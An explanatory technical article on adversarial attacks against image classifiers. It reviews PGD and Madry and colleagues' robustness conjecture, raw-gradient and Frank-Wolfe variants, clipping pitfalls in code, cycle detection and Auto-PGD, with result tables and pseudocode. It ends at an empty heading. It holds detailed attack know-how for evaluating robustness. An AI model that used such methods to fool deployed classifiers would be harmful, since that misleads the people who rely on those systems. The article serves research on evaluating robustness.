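For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow band without extreme outliers. Adversarial training shifted the whole band to much lower values. The runs reached more than one peak. The distances between their end points were close to those between random points of the permitted region, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The region seems to contain a great many separate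 peaks of similar height.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a first-order adversary, meaning an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the image, "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". If so, a network trained to resist PGD should resist every first-order attack. They compared this to modern cryptography, whose security guarantees cover only attackers with limited computing power.

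Their main caveat was that the experiment does not rule out "some isolated maxima with much larger function value". If 3 in every 100,000 starting points led to a much higher peak, the chance that 100,000 runs would all miss it would be about 5%. The experiment is good evidence against peaks that attract a larger share of starts than that, at least for these images, but it provides little evidence about peaks that attract a smaller share. Ten images are also a small sample.

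### Results on two collections

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small network (two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer) with ε = 0.3, a step size of 0.01 and 40 steps. For CIFAR-10 they used a wide residual network with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, a step size of 2 and 7 steps. The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks. The number of gradients is the number of steps times the number of runs.

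| Images | Attack | Runs | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | – | – | 98.8% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | – | – | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1 | 1 | 56.1% |
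| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 1 | 7 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 1 | 20 | 45.8% |

Without adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly and 3.5% of images under 20-step PGD. Training against PGD raised accuracy under attack by 42 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 8. When the same network was trained on FGSM images instead, its accuracy under PGD was 0.0%. Network size also mattered on MNIST, where very small networks could learn the task from clean images but gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

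Using 20 runs lowered MNIST accuracy by almost three points, even though the final losses were very similar. Accuracy depends on whether the loss crosses the threshold at which the label changes, so a slightly higher peak is enough to change the label of an image near that threshold.

The number of steps also limits how far a run can move a pixel. An MNIST pixel that is not near black or white has a feasible interval 0.6 wide, but 40 steps of 0.01 cover only 0.4. If every step raises the pixel's value, it reaches the top of the interval only if it started in the upper two thirds. In CIFAR-10 training, 7 steps of 2 cover 14 of the interval's 16 levels, so one start in eight is too far from a given end to reach it. For an image with no values near black or white, that is about 384 of the 3,072 values. The longer attacks can cross the whole interval, since 100 steps of 0.01 cover 1.0 and 20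 steps of 2 cover 40 levels. Extra steps also allow more changes of direction, so the lower accuracy under the longer attacks may not be due only to the greater distance they can cover. The attack library Torchattacks, which cites the 2017 paper for its PGD, defaults to ten steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255, enough to cross the whole interval.

Mądry and colleagues invited others to beat their results and published the best attacks. The leaderboard in *mnist challenge* (2017), which used a second network trained in the same way, begins with an accuracy of 89.62% under 100-step PGD with 50 restarts. By August 2021, the best submission had lowered this to 88.00%. On the CIFAR-10 network, *cifar10 challenge* (2017) reports an accuracy of 47.04% under a single run of 20-step PGD, 45.21% with ten restarts, and 44.71% under the best other attack. These gaps are small, so the conjecture held up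 fairly well on the networks that inspired it, provided that PGD used restarts. Later researchers found fixed-step PGD much less reliable on other networks.

### One-sided intervals on MNIST

The accuracy of 89.3% on MNIST is almost twice the CIFAR-10 figure, even though the budget is nearly ten times as large. One possible reason is the range clip, which halves the feasible interval for black and white pixels. At ε = 0.3, a black pixel can only take values from 0 to 0.3, and a white pixel from 0.7 to 1. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, found that about 82% of MNIST pixels are near 0 and 8% are near 1.

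Clipping also changes the random start. For a black pixel, half of the random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3 are negative, and clipping sets them to 0, the pixel's clean value. The rest are spread evenly between 0 and 0.3. The pixel therefore starts at 0.075 on average, compared with 0.15 for a uniform draw from its feasible interval. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with about 90% of them near an end of the range, roughly 350 start at or close to their clean values. Clipping also shortens these pixels' feasible intervals, which helps the attacker because 40 steps of 0.01 are enough to cross them. Only pixels with clean values between 0.1 and 0.9 have intervals wider than the 0.4 that those steps can cover.

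*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) measures how much the pixel range shrinks the feasible box. It takes the base-2 logarithm of the box's volume, which is the product of the widths of all the intervals in an image, so halving one interval lowers the result by 1. For an MNIST image at ε = 0.3, the result would be −577 if the range had no effect, and −1361 if the image had only black and white pixels. The actual average was −1297, which is equivalent to halving about 720 of the 784 intervals. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the effect is equivalent to halving only 84 of 3,072.

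Ding and colleagues then tested whether the smaller box explains the robustness by letting PGD leave the valid pixel range. Their adversarially trained MNIST network had 95.1% accuracy both with and without the range limit. On a version of MNIST with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1, removing the limit lowered accuracy only from 98.1% to 96.1%. They rejected the explanation because a much larger box barely helped the attack.

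The distribution of pixel values still affects robustness for some other reason. Ding and colleagues altered the images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and retrained the network for each version. When they smoothed the MNIST digits, adding more grey, accuracy under attack fell to as low as 83.1%, while ordinary training on the smoothed digits still gave about 99% on clean images. When they pushed the colours of CIFAR-10 towards the extremes, accuracy under attack rose from 43.2% to as high as 79.9%. They also considered the distance between images of different classes as an explanation, but found data sets with equal distances and different robustness.

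### What the MNIST network learned

Part of the answer may lie inside the network. Mądry and colleagues inspected the first layer of their adversarially trained MNIST networks and found that only 3 of its 32 filters were active. Each of the three had a single nonzero weight, so it computed

ReLU(αx − β)

for each pixel x, with constants α and β. The output is zero until x exceeds the threshold β/α, then rises in a straight line. In effect, the layer passed on three copies of the image with different thresholds.

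Such a filter removes small changes to the background. If α = 1 and β = 0.35, a black pixel still produces zero when an attacker brightens it to 0.3 or darkens it below 0. If the networks of Ding and colleagues learned similar filters, that would help explain why their attack gained so little from leaving the valid range.

The protection ends soon after the budget passes the threshold. At a budget of 0.35, Eykholt and colleagues measured 34.88% accuracy under attack for a network trained by the 2017 method, compared with 87.13% for one that also rounds each pixel to 0 or 1. Rounding raised the accuracy under attack of a network without adversarial training from 0% to 74.64%. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reports accuracies of 64% for a plain network with rounded inputs and 88% for the network of Mądry and colleagues,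 under many kinds of attack at ε = 0.3.

Adversarial training must have produced more than the thresholds, though. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the features they had seen into a network by hand, but PGD made it misclassify every test image. Those features included unequal biases in the last layer, which made the network less likely to predict certain digits. Rounding probably does better than hand-built ReLU thresholds partly because it also removes small changes to the white strokes, whereas a ReLU filter passes them on.

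Thresholds can also mislead an attacker who relies on gradients. A ReLU filter is flat below its threshold, so its gradient there is zero and has no sign to follow. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the attacker misses nothing if the threshold is higher than 0.3, because no permitted change to a black pixel could have any effect. Under an L2 budget, the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels and push them past the threshold, but cannot tell this from the gradient at the clean image.

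The results of Schott and colleagues fit that account. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the network kept 88% accuracy against an iterative gradient attack but only 37% against the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's decisions. Mądry and colleagues had tested L2 robustness with PGD and reported that the network resisted much larger perturbations. Their conjecture covers only attackers who use gradients, so this result does not refute it, but it shows that a network can resist those attackers and still be vulnerable to others. Schott and colleagues could also fool the network by changing a median of 4 pixels, compared with 9 for an undefended network.

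### Why the budget must stay below one half

On the 0-to-1 scale, every valid pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey square. A classifier that always gives the same image the same label can label that square correctly for only one class. If a test set has ten equally common classes, the classifier's robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 10%.

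Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier defence whose developers had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. At that budget, FGSM misses the grey image because its single step moves a black pixel to 0.7 or, after clipping, leaves it at 0, and moves a white pixel to 0.3 or leaves it at 1. PGD with small steps can stop at 0.5 if the gradient leads it there.

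When ε is below 0.5, purely black-and-white images remain distinguishable in principle. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 and lower a white one from 1 to 0.7, but rounding restores both. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an MNIST model that thresholds its inputs this way withstands L-infinity changes of up to about 0.5. The paper also shows a drawback of this robustness. People read its altered digits as a different number, but thresholding makes them identical to the originals, so the model confidently gives both the original label.

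## Is the sign needed? An attack that keeps the unclipped perturbation

Textbook projected gradient descent moves along the gradient, so colour values with larger gradient entries move further. The standard L-infinity attack keeps only the signs of the entries. That is the best choice for a linear loss, but a network's loss is not linear, so the magnitudes might be useful. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether using the whole gradient improves an L-infinity attack. This change alone usually weakened the attack, and it helped only when they also stopped clipping the stored perturbation.

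### Three updates

Let clip(δ) be the perturbation after clipping to the budget, and let g be the gradient of the loss at the image x + clip(δ). The three attacks differ in how they compute the next δ.

| Attack | Next perturbation |
|---|---|
| PGD | clip(δ) + α·sign(g) |
| Raw PGD | clip(δ) + α·g |
| RGD (raw gradient descent) | δ + α·g |

PGD, raw PGD and RGD all compute the gradient at the clipped image and clip the final perturbation before returning it. PGD and raw PGD also take each step from the clipped perturbation, while RGD steps from the unclipped one, which can be far outside the budget. Storing the unclipped perturbation takes extra memory, but RGD computes no extra gradients. The clip in the formulas enforces only the budget, but the same updates work if it also enforces the valid pixel range.

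Clipping after every step discards much of the information in a raw gradient. Suppose the budget is 8 levels and the first step, α·g, is +40 for one colour value and +9 for another. Raw PGD clips both to +8, so the next step starts as if the two gradients had been equal. If that step is −12 for both values, both end at −4. RGD keeps the unclipped values, 40 and 9, which become 28 and −3. Clipping these gives +8 and −3, so only the second perturbation changes sign. *Constrained Gradient Descent* argues more generally that projecting after each step can work against the attacker's aim.

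The stored excess also delays RGD's response when a gradient reverses. The table below follows the perturbation of one colour value with a budget of 8 levels and a PGD step of 3. For simplicity, it assumes that all three attacks receive the same gradients.

| Step | α·g | PGD | Raw PGD | RGD, hidden | RGD, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | +6 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | +6 | 8 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
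| 4 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| 5 | −3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 9 | 8 |
| 7 | −3 | −4 | −4 | 6 | 6 |

PGD leaves the bound as soon as the gradient reverses, at step 4. RGD first has to undo 10 levels of excess, so its image does not change until step 7. This delay is useful if the reversal is brief, for example because other colour values are still moving, but harmful if the loss peaks inside the interval, since a short attack may end before the value gets back there.

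If RGD starts from zero, its hidden perturbation is always α times the sum of all the gradients so far. With a very large α, almost every entry of the perturbation exceeds the budget in magnitude, so clipping makes the final image close to x + ε·sign(sum of gradients). Because the sign is taken of the sum, not of each gradient, strong gradients count for more than weak ones.

Optimisation researchers already called this approach "lazy" projection. A lazy method adds up gradients and projects only when it needs a permitted point, while a "greedy" method continues from the projected point. *Stochastic Composite Least-Squares Regression with convergence rate O(1/n)* (2017) traces both terms to a 2003 paper by Zinkevich. *Convex Optimization* (2014) shows that a lazy method can keep the greedy method's convergence guarantee on convex problems. Attacks on neural networks are not convex problems,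 so only experiments can show which version works better.

### Seven steps on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues ran the three attacks for seven steps on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, using the CIFAR-10 test images and a budget of 8/255.

| Measure | PGD | Raw PGD | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy after step 1 | 65.51% | 58.74% | 55.65% |
| Robust accuracy after step 3 | 46.74% | 46.70% | 45.14% |
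| Robust accuracy after step 7 | 43.19% | 44.54% | 42.88% |
| Values at the budget bound after step 7 | 86.9% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| Average change per value in step 7 (0-to-1 scale) | 0.0032 | 0.0048 | 0.0017 |

The test set has 10,000 images, so RGD fooled the network on 31 more images than PGD did, and raw PGD fooled it on 135 fewer. Raw PGD was ahead of PGD for three steps and then fell behind.

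PGD brings the most values to the bound because each one moves by α however small its gradient is. Under raw PGD, many values remain unchanged. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) had already explained that gradients near the clean image are small, so a raw-gradient attack needs a large α to make progress, but a large α soon takes it outside the permitted set, where the projection nearly stops it. The example commands on Yang and colleagues' code page use a step size of 0.02 for PGD and 3,000 for RGD, both with a budget of 0.0314. With a step size of 3,000, a gradient entry of 0.00001 moves a value by almost the whole budget.

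A suitable α also varies between images. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one minus the probability of the correct label. For otherwise similar images, the gradient is about 500 times smaller at a probability of 0.999 than at 0.5, while sign steps stay the same size. This may be why raw PGD did badly on an undefended ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, since such networks tend to be very confident. After ten steps at 8/255, it fooled the network on 79.0% of images, compared with 98.8% for PGD and 98.2% for RGD.

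### An upper bound on the gain

Yang and colleagues explain their results partly with a theorem about a network that has one hidden ReLU layer and a squared-error loss. Let L₀ be the loss before a step and L₁ the loss after it. Theorem 1 is the bound

L₁ − L₀ ≤ C·(√L₁ + √L₀)/√2,

where C is a weighted sum of the distances that the clipped colour values move, with weights that depend only on the network. They conclude that a step gains more if it moves the image further or starts from a higher loss.

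The inequality supports less than that. Its left side equals (√L₁ − √L₀)(√L₁ + √L₀), so dividing both sides by the sum of the roots leaves

√L₁ − √L₀ ≤ C/√2.

The earlier loss no longer affects the limit, so it mattered only because the theorem is stated in terms of squared error. The limit is now on how much the root of the loss can rise when the image moves a given distance. An attack therefore gains little if its values barely move, which fits the stuck values of raw PGD. But the limit is the same for a step in a useless direction as for a good step of the same size, so we can't conclude from the theorem that larger movements make an attack stronger.

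The measurements suggest the opposite. From step 4 to step 7, the average changes per value add up to 0.0199 for raw PGD, 0.0158 for PGD and 0.0088 for RGD, while robust accuracy fell by 2.2, 3.6 and 2.3 percentage points respectively. Raw PGD lowered accuracy the least despite moving the furthest, and RGD lowered it slightly more with less than half the movement. One possible reason is that with a large α, a single strong gradient can move a raw PGD value from one bound to the other, and the next can move it back.

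### How much RGD gains on other models

The paper's main comparison covers 19 combinations of model and budget on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. After seven steps, RGD gave a lower robust accuracy than PGD in 17 of these and the same accuracy in two. The median difference was 0.33 percentage points and the largest was 1.15. At a budget of 16/255, the difference shrank as the number of steps rose from 5 to 20. In a 100-step attack with adaptive step sizes, using RGD for the first two steps lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.33 points across 11 models.

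Besides using different updates, PGD began at a random point and RGD at the clean image, because each did better that way. The starting point probably matters little. On the ResNet-18, changing it altered each method's result by at most 0.16 points, and RGD was the stronger attack with either start. The step sizes came from a grid search for the lowest robust accuracy, with candidates from 0.2ε to 2ε for PGD and from 1 to at least 30,000 for the raw methods. An attacker who needs ten trial runs to find a good step size α could use them as ten random restarts of PGD instead. On the 2017 CIFAR-10 network, ten restarts lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, more than RGD gained on any of these models.

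Raw PGD and RGD used the same starting point and list of step sizes, so comparing them isolates the effect of the hidden variable. RGD was the stronger attack in all 19 cases, by up to 5.7 points. The evidence that raw gradients work better without repeated clipping is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they outperform signs.

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, reports that RGD consistently outperforms PGD. This mostly holds for adversarially trained models, but the differences are too small to change the assessment of most defences. On the undefended ResNet-50 networks that Yang and colleagues attacked directly, PGD had the higher success rate in all four settings, by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

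RGD had a larger advantage when images made for one model were tested on another. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an undefended DenseNet-121 misclassified 79.7% of the RGD images made on the ResNet-50 and 65.7% of the PGD images. RGD also seemed better for adversarial training. Replacing PGD with RGD in five-step training raised a ResNet's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 29.3% to 44.7%. But the PGD baseline looks weak. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on seven-step PGD and reached 50.0% under a seven-step PGD attack, while the wide network trained here on five-step PGD reached 37.9%. With ten-step training, RGD's advantage shrank to between 1.7 and 9.0 points, depending on the network.

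### Differentiating through the clip

RGD depends on a coding choice that is easy to get wrong. The program must compute the gradient with respect to the clipped image and then add it to the hidden perturbation. If the clip sits inside the function that the software differentiates, the result is different:

```
# RGD: differentiate with respect to the clipped image
z = x + clip(d)
g = gradient of L(f(z), y) with respect to z
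d = d + α · g

# Faulty version: differentiate through the clip
g = gradient of L(f(x + clip(d)), y) with respect to d
d = d + α · g
```

In the faulty version, the chain rule multiplies each gradient entry by the slope of the clip, which is 1 inside the interval and 0 beyond it. With a budget of 8, a hidden value of 18 therefore has a gradient of zero and stays at 18 for the rest of the attack, even if lowering the colour value would raise the loss. Taking the sign would not help, because the sign of zero is zero. In the ResNet-18 experiment, 34.5% of values were at the bound after the first RGD step, so these would have stopped changing immediately.

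A question on the PyTorch forum, *Exluding torch.clamp() from backpropagation (as tf.stop_gradient in tensorflow)*, describes a network with a single weight that should learn to output 5. The program clips the network's output to between 4 and 6, and the weight gets stuck because the gradient is zero outside that range.

Ordinary PGD mostly avoids the problem because its stored values never go past the bound. Code in another thread, *Confusion about backward of clamp operation*, lets the gradient through when a value equals the upper limit, so a value that PGD has clipped to the bound can still move back.

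### Staying inside without a clip

Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps pixels valid by a change of variables. It writes each colour value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which can be any number. The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve with outputs between −1 and 1, so the colour value always stays between 0 and 1. To enforce the budget as well, let m be the midpoint of a value's feasible interval and h half its width, and write

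z = m + h·tanh(w).

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024) uses this kind of tanh transformation for both constraints, to avoid clipping and the flat spots it can cause.

The curve has a slope everywhere, so no value freezes completely, but it becomes very flat near the ends. When tanh(w) is 0.99, the slope is only 2% of its value at the midpoint. Strong L-infinity perturbations tend to have most values at or near the bound, where this search is slowest. Black and white pixels also can't start at their clean values, because those are at an end of the interval, where w would have to be infinite. *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) starts every value at the midpoint instead. With a budget of 8 levels, a black pixel starts 4 levels brighter than in the clean image.

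Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to enforce the valid range while searching for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen label. With one of their best loss functions and random target labels on MNIST, all three always succeeded. The average L2 size was about the same with ordinary projection, which clips after each step (3.41), as with a tanh change of variables (3.47), but clearly larger with the clip inside the differentiated function (4.11).

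The Frank-Wolfe method, a general algorithm from 1956, stays inside the permitted set by averaging. At each step it finds the point v of the set that would be best if the loss were linear, then moves a fraction γ of the way there:

z ← (1 − γ)·z + γ·v.

Since z and v are both in the set and the set is convex, the new point is in the set too. For an untargeted attack with only an L-infinity budget, v is x + ε·sign(g), so the attack still uses the sign of the gradient even though it has no projection. Chen and colleagues still clip to the valid range after each step. They could avoid this by choosing v as the best corner of the feasible box, which is an FGSM image after range clipping.

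The averaging makes the step size depend on a value's current perturbation. With ε = 8 and γ = 0.25, the perturbation of a value that starts at its clean level and always moves up grows to 2, 3.5, 4.6 and then 5.5 over the first four steps, approaching the bound more and more slowly. If the gradient reverses when the perturbation is +8, the perturbation falls to +4 in one step.

Chen and colleagues tested this idea on Inception v3 with targeted attacks on 250 ImageNet images at a budget of 0.05. PGD and Frank-Wolfe both succeeded every time. PGD needed 8.7 steps on average and produced an average distortion of 0.049, while Frank-Wolfe needed 4.8 steps and produced an average distortion of 0.019. Their Frank-Wolfe attack also uses momentum, which combines the current gradient with earlier ones. A sign-based attack with momentum needed 5.0 steps, so most of the gain in speed seems to come from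 momentum. The smaller distortion helps an attacker hide the change, but it does not lower robust accuracy at a fixed budget.

Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) tested several newer variants in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, but their tables of Frank-Wolfe results cover only L1 budgets. Avoiding projection can save time under L1, where it is harder to compute. Under L-infinity, projection takes only two comparisons per colour value.

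### Signs and magnitudes in work since 2025

Recent papers treat the sign step as a gradient step with a separate scale for each colour value, since sign(g) = g/|g| whenever g is not zero. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) replaces |g| with the root mean square of that colour value's gradients so far. This keeps some information about magnitude without needing step sizes in the thousands. In ten-step attacks on a ResNet-34 at 8/255, the new version succeeded on 99.8% of 1,000 images, the basic iterative method on 99.6%, and PGD on 98.7%. Every method used steps of ε/10, which put PGD at a disadvantage because it starts from a random point and ten such steps cover only half the allowed interval.

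Other variants, mostly designed to fool models that the attacker cannot inspect, recover part of what the sign or the clip removes. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) describes one that chooses step sizes from a fixed set, with larger steps for larger gradients. Another passes the part of a step that exceeds the budget to neighbouring pixels.

Discarding gradient magnitudes may also help an attack when a defence disturbs them. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compared ordinary image classifiers with ones trained by reinforcement learning. Without adversarial training, the reinforcement-learning models were much more robust under L2 attacks that used the full gradient. Under L-infinity sign attacks, their lead never exceeded 4 percentage points. The paper concludes that the sign step bypasses the disturbance.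 This is plausible, but the two attacks also used different norms and budgets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sign. Running RGD on the same models at the same L-infinity budget would be a more direct test.

The main theoretical objection to the sign is that its steps do not shrink near a peak. Taking the sign multiplies each gradient entry g by α/|g|, which grows without limit as g approaches zero, so the value keeps moving by α. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, link this to a drop in how well attacks transfer between models. Images made on a ResNet-50 with the basic iterative method fooled Inception v3 in 37.1% of cases after two steps but only 15.5% after twenty. They prove that a version with shrinking steps converges if the loss is concave. A concave loss never dips between two points below both of their values, but the losses that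 Mądry and colleagues measured between PGD end points in 2017 did, so the proof does not cover them.

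## Fixed steps that run in circles: cycle detection and adaptive step sizes

Because its steps do not shrink, a PGD run that has found a peak often returns to an image it has already visited and then repeats the same loop. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues use this to detect runs that cannot succeed and stop them early, without changing their result. Earlier researchers treated the loops as a weakness and looked for steps that avoid them.

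### Why a revisited image proves a loop

With a budget ε of 8 levels and a step of 2 (ε/4), a colour value that starts at its clean level, far from black and white, can only have a perturbation of −8, −6, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Clipping adds no other values because 8 is a multiple of 2.

Clipping to the valid pixel range can add reachable levels. A pixel with a clean value of 250 has a feasible interval from 242 to 255. It can rise to 252 and 254, and the next step would take it to 256, which clipping lowers to 255. From there it can move down through the odd levels to 243, and one more step would take it to 241, which clipping raises to 242. It can therefore reach all 14 levels in its interval. A black pixel can reach only five levels: 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. With this step size, no pixel can reach more than 16 levels.

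An image with 3,072 values and nine possible positions for each has 9 to the power of 3,072 possible perturbations, a number with more than 2,900 digits. An endless run must eventually repeat one of them, but that guarantee is useless if the repeat takes so long. When a repeat does occur, it determines the rest of the run. The same image always gives the same gradient, and the step and the clip involve no chance, so the next image depends only on the current one. The run therefore follows the same path back to the repeated image, and if no image in this loop has fooled the model, continuing the run will not produce one that does.

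The proof fails if the next step depends on anything besides the current image. With momentum, the next step also depends on earlier steps. RGD keeps the unclipped perturbation, which can be different when the attack returns to the same visible image. A network with random components can give two different gradients for the same image.

### A loop in two dimensions

Suppose an image has only two colour values, so that the feasible box is a square around the clean image. The budget is again 8 and the step 2. The loss has its peak at a perturbation of (11, 3), beyond the right-hand edge of the square, and the gradient always points towards it. PGD then visits

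(0, 0), (2, 2), (4, 4), (6, 2), (8, 4), (8, 2), (8, 4), (8, 2), …

Each step moves the first value past the edge, and the clip returns it to 8. The second value jumps back and forth across 3. This run never reaches the best point in the square, (8, 3), but a run with steps of 1 would. A loop therefore means that one run has failed, but a different step size may still find an adversarial example for the image.

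Most values in a real image seem to behave like the first one. Doldo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradient signs of successive steps on a CIFAR-10 network. When the attack was looping between two images, the similarity settled near 0.7. The cosine similarity of two sets of signs is 1 − 2p, where p is the share that differ, so about 15% of the signs changed at each step. A value whose sign stays the same can return to its earlier position only if it is saturated, meaning that it has reached an end of its interval and cannot move further, so the other 85% of values must have been saturated.

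### Twelve models and up to 1,000 steps

The modified attack needs only a record of past perturbations:

```
seen = empty set
d = 0
repeat up to 1,000 times:
    d = clip(d + α · sign(gradient at x + d))
    if x + d fools the model: stop (success)
    if d is in seen: stop (failure)
    add d to seen
```

To save memory, the program stores a hash of each perturbation (a short number computed from it) instead of the perturbation itself. If two different perturbations had the same hash, the program would end the run by mistake, but this should be very rare.

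Doldo and colleagues tested the method on twelve models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard and collection of robust image classifiers introduced by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020). Every run started at the clean image and used steps of ε/4, with a budget ε of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets. Robust accuracy was identical with and without cycle detection for all twelve models.

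| Model | Images | Robust accuracy | Reduction in steps | Median steps on images that resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.15% | 90.8% | 82 |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 59.27% | 91.0% | 79 |
| XCiT-S12 | ImageNet | 42.70% | 89.9% | 88 |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 55.03% | 41.7% | 578 |
| MixedNUTS | ImageNet | 67.52% | 91.8% | 72 |
| Adaptive smoothing, EDM version | CIFAR-100 | 44.93% | 1.7% | 1,000 |
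| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-100 | 38.93% | 95.6% | 37 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 96.2% | 34 |
| Adaptive smoothing, TRADES version | CIFAR-100 | 40.22% | 1.7% | 1,000 |
| Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 45.8% | 442 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-10 | 59.05% | 95.4% | 40 |
| PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 59.61% | 96.4% | 33 |

The ordinary PGD in this comparison also stopped as soon as it fooled the model, so all the savings come from detecting cycles. When PGD succeeded, it took a median of three steps on eleven of the models and two on the other. The rest of the computation went into images on which PGD never succeeded. According to Doldo and colleagues, three common attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) kept running even after a success, so if a user asked for 1,000 steps, they ran all 1,000 on every image.

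Cycle detection barely helped with the two adaptive-smoothing models, which combine a standard network, a robust network and a third that mixes their outputs. Doldo and colleagues do not explain why. Combining networks cannot be the whole reason, because MixedNUTS also combines them and its runs began to cycle early.

Because of these loops, doubling the number of steps is a weaker check on an attack. On the PreActResNet-18, half of the unsuccessful runs had returned to an earlier image by step 33 and were repeating the same cycle. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 can't change the outcome of those runs, even if the search was poor, but a different step size or starting point can.

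### Random steps and the choice of step size

*WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) described PGD runs that oscillate between two points or get trapped in cycles, although Doldo and colleagues later wrote that nobody had documented the loops before. To prevent this, *WITCHcraft* multiplies each gradient sign by its own random step size, redrawn at every iteration from between 0 and 2a, so that the average step is a. In the two-dimensional example, the second value would soon land close to 3.

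They attacked the CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues.

| Network | Steps | Robust accuracy, fixed steps | Robust accuracy, random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 47.04% | 45.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| MNIST | 100 | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST | 500 | 91.91% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, random steps gained 1.1 points in a short attack and almost nothing in a long one. Chiang and colleagues also found that ordinary PGD did better with a tuned fixed step than with the published settings, so part of the gain may come from comparing against a poorly chosen default step.

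No single fixed step is best for every model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compares steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, on 43 models. Momentum with a step of ε/4 gave the lowest average robust accuracy, but on some models 2ε did far better. A step of 2ε spans the whole interval, so without momentum every value with a nonzero gradient lands on one of the interval's two ends, and the attack tests only corners of the feasible box. Croce and Hein compare this to an informed random search.

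### How Auto-PGD chooses its step

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the user sets only the number of steps, not the step size. The attack starts with a step size of 2ε to explore the feasible box, then reduces it when progress slows.

Each update takes an ordinary sign step and projects it, then mixes the result with the previous movement:

z = P(xₖ + η·sign(g))
xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75·(z − xₖ) + 0.25·(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

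Here η is the current step size and P is projection onto the feasible box. Suppose a value's perturbation has just fallen from 6 to 2, the step size is 4 and the gradient is now positive. An ordinary step would return it to 6 and complete a cycle. Auto-PGD instead moves it by 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2, to 4.

At fixed checkpoints, the program decides whether to halve η. In a run of 100 steps these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early phases are the longest. It halves η if either of two conditions holds:

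- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left η unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

A loop of two images raises the loss on at most half of its steps, which meets the first condition. In a loop of five images, the loss could rise four times and fall once. That 80% success rate would not meet the first condition, but the highest loss would stop improving, which would meet the second. After halving η, the attack also returns to the image with the highest loss so far, since a finer search makes most sense around the best point. With a budget of 8 levels, the step size starts at 16 levels and, if every checkpoint halves it, falls to one eighth of a level by step 93.

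On the 43 models, Croce and Hein gave every method five runs of 100 steps with the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD produced a lower robust accuracy than all six fixed-step versions on 32 of them. Its robust accuracy averaged 54.00%, against 54.84% for the best fixed-step version. The gain over a well-chosen step size is modest, and the main benefit is that users don't have to choose one.

### When the gradient is the problem

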